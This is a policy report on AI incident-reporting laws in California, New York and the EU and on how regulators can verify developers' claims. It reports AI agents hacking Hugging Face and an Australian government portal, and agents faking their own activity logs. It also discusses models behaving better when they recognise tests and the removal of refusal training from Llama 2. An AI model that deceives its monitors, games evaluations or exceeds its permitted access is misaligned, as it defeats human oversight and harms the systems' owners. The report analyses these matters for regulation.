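A regulator could check Larkfield's 99% refusal rate if it had the list of 1,000 dangerous requests that the company used for both training and testing. If Larkfield put that list on its website, attackers would know which requests to reword. Much of what a regulator would most like to know would also help attackers if it were published. A report that an agent broke into someone's server, for example, may describe a weakness that the owner hasn't fixed yet.

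Confidentiality also makes it easier for companies to report quickly. A company that describes an incident within three days will get some details wrong, and its lawyers will object less if the first version goes only to a government office.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains why California relies on companies' own reports. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which government bodies can try to verify. This approach works only if the reporting rules cover the events that matter.

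### Technical documentation in the EU

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. It must cover how the provider trained and tested the model, the results of its evaluations, and basic facts such as the number of parameters and the energy used. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

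The provider keeps this documentation and hands it over only at the request of a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter set of information directly from the provider.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. The code includes a template, the Model Documentation Form, which marks who may receive each item. For example, Larkfield would tell its business customers what kinds of input the model accepts, but could disclose the amount of training compute only to officials.

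Signatories with a systemic-risk model must also send the AI Office a safety report without being asked. The report describes what the model can do, which risks the company found, how it tested for them and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the Code allows a short delay in some cases. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so customers may be using the model before the office has finished its review.

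This filing is much fuller than anything California or New York requires, but it is still required only if the developer releases the model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a safety report on that model was never due.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

California's and New York's rules partly cover models that stay inside the company. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models in-house than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Large developers send both states quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from this internal use.

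A developer can propose a different schedule. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the developer only has to specify a reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing, whereas in New York the office must agree to the schedule. Larkfield could therefore tell California that it will report every six months, while New York could still require a report every three months.

National Law Review reports that New York's current guidance requires each summary within 30 days after the end of the calendar quarter. If Larkfield assesses its model in August 2027, the summary is due by 30 October. An assessment finished on 1 July would have the same deadline, so the state might not hear about it for 121 days. That is a long delay if the assessment found something alarming and Larkfield's engineers use the model every day.

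The reporting clause covers "any assessment" but doesn't require the developer to carry one out. That duty has to come from the developer's framework, which must describe how the developer assesses the risks of internal use. A company that commits in its framework to one assessment a year might have little to put in the other three quarterly summaries. Neither state prescribes how long or detailed a summary must be, so Larkfield could leave its one worrying test result out of a summary as easily as out of its public report. It might be more reluctant to leave it out of the summary, though, because an official can phone its named contact and ask.

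### What counts as a critical safety incident

Incident reports are meant to reach the authorities much faster. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident as any of the following, and California's definition is nearly identical:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
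- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

#### Injury

Suppose a thief steals a copy of Larkfield's model weights from its office. Larkfield doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt, but it probably does if the thief knocks over a guard who breaks a wrist. The theft is equally dangerous to the public in both cases. The most serious injuries might come a year later, when someone uses the stolen model in an attack, and Larkfield may never learn that the attacker had its weights.

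A California State Assembly committee analysis described incident reporting as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". In the final law, only the clause on deception covers dangerous events that caused no harm.

The injury requirement also weakens the 24-hour warning, which applies when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If Larkfield loses control of a model that is about to cut the power to a hospital, the event isn't yet a critical safety incident under the loss-of-control clause, because it hasn't injured anyone. The wording therefore doesn't clearly require Larkfield to call the police, though any sensible company would.

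#### "Materially increased" risk

In January 2028, Larkfield's engineers found that a copy of the model had been writing false entries in the monitoring logs. Suppose the safety team then raised its estimate of the yearly chance that the model causes a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The estimated risk has tripled but is still tiny. The definition doesn't specify whether the threefold increase or the extra two chances in 100,000 is what counts. Nobody can measure such small probabilities precisely, either.

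Larkfield could also argue that the risk hasn't increased, because the model could already deceive its monitors last week and only the company's knowledge has changed. This argument shouldn't succeed, since it would exclude almost every discovery of deception. It makes more sense to compare the current risk with the risk the developer believed existed before the incident.

Larkfield itself first decides whether the increase is material. If it decides that the increase isn't, the state may never learn that the question arose. National Law Review advises companies to assess events against the definition and document their conclusions, which would at least leave a record for investigators.

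#### When the developer knew

California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, while New York's 72-hour deadline starts once there is a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield sees strong evidence of a critical safety incident on Monday, but a committee doesn't classify it as one until Friday. Larkfield could argue that California's deadline runs from Friday, but its New York report would already be late by then.

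New York's wording is better, but it still depends on someone noticing. A warning in a log that nobody reads probably doesn't start the reporting period in either state, so a developer with poor monitoring may get more time to report than one with good monitoring.

### How the deadlines compare

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for these reports.

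| Rule | What has happened | Deadline | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery |
| New York, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A determination, or enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| California and New York | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery of the risk |
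| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Learning that the model was involved |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Learning that the model was involved |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | Learning that the model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Learning that the model was involved |

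New York's deadline for reporting most incidents is shorter than the Code's, but the Code covers more incidents. Under the Code, the theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody gets hurt.

The Code also requires the company to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then to send a final report. In California and New York, a developer that learns more "may" amend its first report. Larkfield could therefore file only its short statement from Thursday morning, when it knew least about the incident.

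### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. The main dates are:

- **May:** OpenAI detects irregular activity, as it later acknowledged, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.
- **9–13 July:** The agents carry out about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators later recovered, by the account in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.
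- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, according to its own technical report.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public, as Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* describes.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a fuller account.

OpenAI also briefed the European Commission before its public disclosure. The FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI did, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

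#### Did the law require a report?

Of the two states' laws, only California's was in force. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This looks right for three of the four parts of the definition. The attack didn't injure anyone, as far as is publicly known, and it caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

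It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies. Mission Local reports that the research group METR found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could exploit software flaws, and a test of hacking isn't obviously "designed to elicit" deception of the developer, so the exception for evaluations may not apply.

The remaining question is whether catastrophic risk materially increased. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, and both kinds of conduct appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. But Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for the test, so the attack is weaker evidence of how its models would behave in ordinary use.

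Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to descriptions of the agents as "rogue", because they were pursuing a task that OpenAI had set them. This is a reasonable point about wording, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because the definition covers deceptive techniques regardless of motive.

A court could rule either way on the deception clause. Snow also gave his view about two weeks before METR's report made the faked logs public, though the state may have known more than the public did.

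New York uses the same definition, so the same question would have arisen there. In the EU, the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better, though it is unclear whether it covers a test that relied mainly on an unreleased model. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two models, only one of them unreleased, so OpenAI couldn't easily have argued that the whole event fell outside the rules for models on the market.

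#### Would the deadlines have helped?

If all these rules had applied, with deadlines counted from 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due in New York by 23 July, at the AI Office by 25 July and in California by 4 August. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it moved faster than any of these deadlines required, disclosing the incident publicly on 21 July.

The delay came earlier, when OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May but didn't connect its agents to the attack until a week after the attack ended. When New York's clock started would depend on questions such as whether the warning signs in May were enough to support a reasonable belief. Outside investigators couldn't answer that question because, Mission Local reports, OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin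 of Encode called it an "open question" what OpenAI knew and when.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later. The access is apparently one of the incidents in California's suit against OpenAI, because IBTimes UK reports that the complaint cites Australian government websites. The allegations remain unproven.

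Eighty-four days is far longer than any of the deadlines, but the deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, not from when it happens. If the developer knew on 18 June what had happened, and the incident was reportable, a report would have been due in California by 3 July and in New York by 21 June, had New York's law been in force. If it discovered the access on 8 September while going through old logs, a report on 10 September would have met even New York's deadline. The two known dates don't show whether the developer waited twelve weeks to report what it knew or reported it within two days.

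The developer probably had no duty to report to California in any case. The agent accessed a government website, not a model's weights, and there is no public evidence that the incident injured anyone. The deception clause might apply if the agent also hid its actions from its developer in a dangerous enough way. The EU's Code could cover the access as a cybersecurity breach, but it is unclear how far the Code applies to an incident entirely outside Europe.

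Australia might not have learned of the intrusion even if the developer had filed a perfect report. A developer reports to Cal OES in California and to the AI Office in the EU. California's law lets the state pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to report serious breaches of the personal information it holds, so the duty falls on the agency whose system the intruder entered, and the agency can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

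None of these laws clearly required the developer to tell the Australian government. The law would fix this if it required developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission. Such a rule would also be easier to apply than a test of catastrophic risk. The owner usually needs the information most urgently, because it has to repair the vulnerability.

### What California has received

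Developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries through a secure portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can use it too, so Hugging Face could have filed a report about OpenAI's agents. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

There appears to be no public count of either kind of filing, and no published report that any developer has filed one. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

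California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the state's first annual report on incidents as due on 1 January 2027. If Cal OES treats other events as it treated Hugging Face, the report may contain very little. An empty report could mean either that nothing qualified or that companies did not report incidents that did.

The internal-use summaries would be a better test of compliance than incident reports because missing ones are easier to spot. Every large developer that has assessed the risks of using its own frontier models should have sent some by now. SB 53 requires the annual report to cover only incidents, but Cal OES could voluntarily publish the number of summaries without revealing their contents.

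### Proposals to report more incidents

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, including Hadfield. The recommendations don't change SB 53 by themselves.

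OpenAI also wants a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would help developers discover such conduct earlier, and it would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring an estimate of catastrophic risk. But the proposal, as quoted, only requires monitoring, so California would still have to require developers to report what they find.

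A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is partly reasonable, since regulators could miss a serious report among many trivial ones. But a wider definition would probably be manageable, judging by the known numbers. If ten developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, roughly the total that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators, the state would receive about 15 reports a week. A small team could read those, especially if developers had to flag cases in which an agent reached a computer outside the company.

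*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, to expand incident reporting. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict.

Such a federal law could replace reporting to the states. California and New York can each designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer may then choose to follow that rule instead. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California has no such requirement, so Cal OES could receive fewer reports than it does now.

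### Secrecy and sharing

Freedom-of-information laws normally give people a right to request government documents, but California exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its Public Records Act. It also limits access to internal-use reports to staff with a "specific need to know".

New York's version of the exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers internal-use reports "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the exemption doesn't protect these reports. A court would probably look at what the legislature meant, and trade secrets may have other protection, but the state would do better to correct the section number before someone sues.

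The exemptions don't stop officials from sharing reports with one another. New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include other states. California's narrower sharing clause mentions incident reports and reports from employees, but not internal-use summaries, and its list of recipients doesn't include other states.

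Narayan proposes that New York share its reports nationwide through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The platform suits New York's AI office, which is part of the state's financial regulator, and Narayan argues that using it would require no new legislation. A secure channel matters because New York's exemption applies only to the state's own freedom-of-information law. If the office emailed a report to another state, whether a journalist could obtain the copy would depend on that state's law.

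States without a frontier law have the most to gain from shared reports. Alabama joined a multi-state letter to OpenAI in August 2026, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) then issued a subpoena to learn about the company's oversight and safeguards. Access to a shared report might have given his office a starting point without a legal demand. But each additional office with access increases the risk of a leak, so it would be safer to share incident reports widely and internal-use summaries only with states that have staff to assess them.

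The platform could contain only what developers had filed. If New York interpreted its definition the way Cal OES interprets California's, a developer would not have to file anything about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and Alabama would still need its subpoena.

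## The information the duties depend on, and how it can be checked

Almost everything a regulator learns about a model originally comes from its developer. How far the regulator should trust this information depends on whether the developer can measure what it reports and whether anyone else has a record that could contradict it.

### What each reader needs

An official who wants to fine a company needs to know who owns it and whether its model is over the legal threshold. An official dealing with a stolen model needs to know what the model can do and whom to contact immediately. Someone drafting new rules can wait longer, but needs comparable figures from several developers.

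Kolt and colleagues and McKernon and colleagues both list what developers should report, and the lists overlap heavily. The table covers the main items.

| Item | Main use | Who holds it | How well it can be measured | How fast it goes out of date | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Knowing whom to contact or sue | The developer, its investors, company registries | Very well, unless shell companies hide an owner | Slowly, except after a sale | Small |
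| Training compute | Deciding which rules apply | The developer and its chip or cloud suppliers | Fairly well, if the developer is honest | With each further round of training | Modest |
| Training data | Spotting dangerous material and legal claims | The developer and its data suppliers | The amount well, the contents poorly | With each further round of training | Mostly commercial |
| Architecture | Making sense of the other figures | The developer | Size well; the design needs an expert's description | Within months | High, if rivals can copy a new method |
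| Capabilities | Judging how dangerous a model is | The developer and outside testers | Poorly | Whenever someone finds a better way to use the model | High, if the report includes methods that worked |
| Safeguards | Judging whether misuse is likely | The developer and outside testers | Only against the attacks that testers tried | Overnight, if someone finds a way round them | High |
| Security | Protecting the weights | The developer and its suppliers | Practices are easy to list, but their strength is hard to test | Within days, if someone finds a flaw | Very high |
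| Use | Finding misuse and seeing who depends on a model | The developer and its business customers; often nobody, for downloaded weights | Volume well, purpose poorly | Daily | Loss of customers' privacy |
| Incidents | Warning victims and fixing faults | The developer, the victim or both | Known incidents fairly well, unnoticed ones not at all | Within hours | High until someone fixes the flaw |

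The information that would help officials most in an emergency is mostly the information that would do the most harm if it leaked. Kolt and colleagues include detailed hardware information in their list, but McKernon and colleagues leave it out because they worry that a list of data centres would help saboteurs. They note that a 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management affected 22.1 million records. They would instead ask for less sensitive facts, such as the number and type of chips, the total computing capacity, any major hardware changes and the name of any cloud company that hosts the model. This is a good compromise, because capacity multiplied by time sets an upper limit on how much compute a developer could have used.

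McKernon and colleagues want figures for parameters and compute to be accurate to within 10%, and the amount of training data to within 5%. They would measure the error in compute against an independent assessment, but most models don't have one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

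### Why capability results are the weakest item

Compute at least has a true value, whereas a capability result depends on the test, how hard the tester tried, and possibly whether the model detected that it was being tested.

Tests quickly become too easy for leading models. In 2025 and 2026, these models reached top or nearly top marks on several tests that had been very hard when researchers published them. If every new model scores 98% on a test, the scores don't show which one is more capable. High scores also weaken a common safety argument. A developer can argue that its model is unlikely to help with a biological weapon because it fails basic questions about viruses, but can't use that argument once the model passes. Passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, because answering questions is easier than laboratory work.

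Test results can depend heavily on how much effort the developer puts into testing. Suppose Larkfield's model succeeds at a hacking task on 5% of attempts. If Larkfield gives it one attempt, the report will probably record a failure. If it gives the model 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Larkfield could honestly report either result, but a criminal can keep trying. Better software tools or fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that a quick test misses. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, whose makers took Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and easily removed the training that made it refuse harmful requests.

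Developers have strong reason to get the best performance from a model on tests whose results they will advertise, but much less reason to do so when a high score could delay the model's release.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported models that wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 900 of 1,000 test tasks. It will misbehave in about five of the remaining 100, and the developer will report a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true one. An AI developer could report a false result like this without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen, which deliberately installed software to cheat emissions tests.

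Capability results are still worth reporting if officials get enough detail to judge them. McKernon and colleagues ask for the methods and, where possible, the result of each task. Larkfield would then have to say how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how long the testers worked. McKernon and colleagues also suggest testing for specific known threats, since no test yet shows that a model is safe overall. They warn that the public may read a pass on such tests as proof of general safety.

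### Records of chips and computing time

Many developers rent at least some of their chips from cloud companies, which keep records for billing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that these companies check developers' claims much as banks check on their customers.

Cloud companies' bills show what kind of chips a customer used, how many and for how long, and are very hard for the customer to alter. The companies also record power use and traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. They normally can't see a customer's code or data, so they can't check what data a model was trained on or whether its developer ran a particular safety test.

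Billing records are enough to show that some customers did not cross a threshold with the chips they rented. A company that rents 15,000 chips for 60 days, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, can perform at most about 7.8 × 10^25 operations on them. That is below the American threshold, whatever the company used the chips for.

When a customer has rented enough chips to cross the threshold, the cloud company has to work out whether it was training a model, serving users or simulating the weather. Heim and colleagues report that software trained on records of chip activity has identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy in research settings. Even at that accuracy, most flags can be wrong if frontier training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company has 2,000 large jobs to sort, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It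 finds 19 of the runs but also flags 99 other jobs, so about five in six flags are wrong. Heim and colleagues accept that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each flag leads to a report to a regulator. They would ask customers to declare what they are running and follow up on doubtful cases.

A developer that wants to avoid detection can split its work between cloud providers, as criminals split a large bank transfer into several small ones. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, so that part of a very large run looks suspicious even if it is below the threshold. They also want common reporting standards, which would make the parts easier to add up.

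The bigger gap is that some leading developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to these developers, but each developer would then be checking itself. The chip manufacturer would still know how many chips it sold to the developer, but not how the developer used them.

Governments have gone only part of the way towards such a system. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal doesn't appear to have become a final rule, and it wouldn't have covered an American developer renting American chips. Ansari thinks identity checks are technically straightforward for a single provider but hard to coordinate among several, so a customer turned away by one could go to another.

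### Measuring the computation itself

A data centre's owner could show that it didn't carry out a large training run by proving that its chips were busy with something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting and proposes adding up the work that the owner can prove and subtracting it from the centre's total capacity. A centre with 50,000 chips at an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second each can perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the owner proves that 5.8 × 10^26 of these were used to answer customers' questions, only 5 × 10^25 are left, which is too few for a run above the American threshold.

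The hard part is verifying what developers report. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its compute to serve users and 20% for training, when the whole data centre is being used for one training run. Ordinary accounts might not reveal this.

One remedy is to repeat a random sample of the work. If the developer says its model gave a certain answer to a certain input, an inspector with the same model can rerun the input and see whether the answer is identical. If half of the claimed answers are false, ten random checks will catch at least one false answer 99.9% of the time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that a day's checks on a service with as much traffic as OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models, would take between 1/100,000 and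 about 1/600 of the service's own compute. But the inspector would need access to the model and to real customers' inputs, which raises security and privacy problems.

Declared and actual totals can also differ for innocent reasons. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they might perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations in a run that the developer honestly reports as 10^25. An inspector has to know whether the law counts the repeats before accusing anyone of understating the total.

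Chips could eventually record the number of operations used in training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure processors that attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, so that an inspector could trace a finished model back to its random starting weights and add up the operations. Even so, a developer might describe the stages of one long training run as several unrelated runs. Some current chips already count operations, but Ansari considers these counters too easy to tamper with. Purpose-built versions are no help with the laws already in force, since he cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough.

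Electricity meters are available now and can show that a site is running a very large number of machines. Infrared images can reveal a data centre that nobody declared. Both are useful for deciding where to ask questions, but a meter can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often power records would raise a false alarm.

### Testing by governments and outside evaluators

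None of these records shows what a model can do. Someone has to test the model to find out, and until recently European officials could do so only if developers let them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to a cybersecurity model. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model that had set off a debate about AI and cyberattacks, but had not gained access. The only government testers who had used Mythos directly were at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with developers, so a developer could refuse.

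A government tester can find out whether a safeguard is easy to get round or a dangerous ability is greater than the developer reported, but only if it knows the model exists. It also has to be sure that the version it tests is the one on sale, because a small later change could undo the safeguards. And it faces the same problems of effort and recognition as the developer, with less time and knowledge of the model.

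Outside evaluators are in a similar position but work for private organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says that EU law requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. These experts can repeat a test and notice that it was too easy. But the developer usually decides what they may see, as OpenAI did when it limited the Hugging Face investigators to 18 days of records. A developer may also prefer evaluators who don't cause trouble. McKernon and colleagues point to the credit-rating agencies, whose flawed ratings contributed to the financial crisis of 2008, as a reason for a government to run its own register. An outside evaluation is therefore most convincing when the evaluator publishes what it asked for and what the developer refused.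 (A law could also make independent audits compulsory.)

### Employees, and penalties for false statements

If Larkfield dropped a worrying test result from a report, the cloud company wouldn't know. The person who ran the test would.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that employees and contractors can report violations to the EU's AI Office anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. These questions matter because an anonymous tip is often too vague to act on. In New York, the attorney general publicised a portal for tech workers in September 2026, Spangler reports.

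Anonymity has limits in small teams. If only four people saw the missing result, their employer may guess who reported it, even if the inbox is secure. Employees also can't report what nobody at the company has noticed.

People outside the company have weaker channels for complaints. The AI Office's general complaints tool requires complainants to identify themselves and doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Businesses that build products on a model can formally complain about its provider. They are well placed to notice when the model doesn't match its documentation, but they may not want to annoy a supplier they depend on.

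Fines make the other checks more effective but can't replace them, because the expected fine is zero if a company has no chance of being caught, and because fines can't correct an honest mistake. With a 10% chance of being caught, a company facing California's maximum of $1 million for one violation has an expected fine of $100,000, which is trivial for a large developer. In the EU, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and its expected fine at the same odds would be €60 million.

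### The EU's first requests

The Commission has been able to demand information from model providers since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists its main powers as requesting technical documentation, evaluating models, ordering corrective steps and imposing fines. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it in extreme cases, and that it is building its own secure facilities to test the most advanced models.

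A formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't sufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. These powers are an advantage over a system that only receives filings, because an official who finds a vague sentence can insist on an explanation.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) also reported that the Commission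 was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said the replies concerned safety and security. A missing public summary is an easy violation to find because anyone can check whether one has been published.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's attacks. On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

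Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission sent the questions because it still lacked an overall picture, even though the companies had filed incident reports. It had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Penalties for false statements can't make developers report what they haven't noticed. To learn of those incidents, regulators need developers to monitor their models better, and they need to hear from victims.

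It is also unclear whether these powers cover incidents inside a developer's laboratory. The AI Act has exemptions for research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. They expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, though perhaps not until January. The Commission itself said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

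### Who reads the filings

Kolt and colleagues think a government office needs four things before it receives sensitive reports: secure storage, technical skill, the authority and resources to act, and independence. It is not clear that any office has all four.

The EU has the broadest legal powers. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, though outside advisers can't read documents day to day. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office follows the technology closely enough to have briefed an advisory forum in November on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The UK's institute has more experience of testing the leading models but can't compel developers to cooperate. New York's office had one full-time employee in late September. California sends the reports to an emergency-services agency, and it is unclear how many of its staff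 could assess a frontier model.

Comparable budgets for this work don't appear to be public. New York, at least, can charge its costs to the developers, so it may have less trouble raising money than hiring specialists. People who can judge a safety test can usually earn far more at the companies they would supervise.

Suppose, as a rough illustration with invented figures, that ten large developers each produce eight documents a year: four summaries of internal risk, three transparency reports and a revised framework. If a specialist needs three working days to read each one properly and compare it with earlier versions, reading all 80 would take 240 days, slightly more than one person's working year. Three or four specialists would therefore have time to read everything and follow up the worst cases. Repeating the developers' tests would take a much larger team, with its own computers and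 secure access to the models.

### A developer that reports half its compute

Northmere, another invented company, has $2 billion in revenue and trains its first large model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations. It uses 50,000 chips for 104 days. Each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed. Northmere wants to avoid the frontier laws of California and New York, so it claims to have used 9 × 10^25 operations, just below their threshold.

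Neither state requires a company to file its training compute, so in the United States Northmere simply doesn't register or publish a framework. If it sells the model in the EU, it must also give the Commission an estimate of that compute. Northmere gains nothing in the EU by halving the figure, because even the false figure is far above the threshold there. But if it reported the true figure, the Commission would have a document that contradicts its position in New York.

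Several people have records that could expose the lie.

| Record | Who has it | What it shows | What could hide the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The cloud company | 125 million, where the false total implies 62.5 million | Renting from two cloud companies |
| How busy the chips were | Some cloud companies | 40% of top speed, if Northmere claims 20% | Using its own data centre |
| Electricity | The power company | About 175 gigawatt-hours, if each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts | Other work on the same site |
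| Cost of renting chips | Northmere's accountants | About $126 million at the 2024 price, twice what the false total implies | Accounts that put all computing costs together |
| Parameters and training tokens | The AI Office, if it asks | 1 trillion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, which give 1.8 × 10^26 | A second lie about the number of tokens |
| Training logs | Northmere's engineers | The true total | Nobody reports it |

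Outsiders who only use the model are unlikely to notice. Its performance may look too good for 9 × 10^25 operations, but Northmere can attribute that to better training methods. If efficiency triples each year, less than eight months' progress would account for a factor of two. Public estimates based on the size of a company's data centres are also far too imprecise to detect a difference of that size.

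The cloud company could most easily notice the false total because it sees the chip-hours, but only if someone tells it what Northmere claimed. It has no reason to compare the chip-hours with a confidential estimate in Brussels. If Northmere divides the work equally between two cloud companies, each sees about 9 × 10^25 operations, which matches the false total.

An engineer is more likely to expose Northmere. Dozens of people on a training team may know roughly how many chips they used and for how long, so any of them could estimate the total compute. To expose the company, one of them would also have to know that it had filed a different figure or had told New York nothing.

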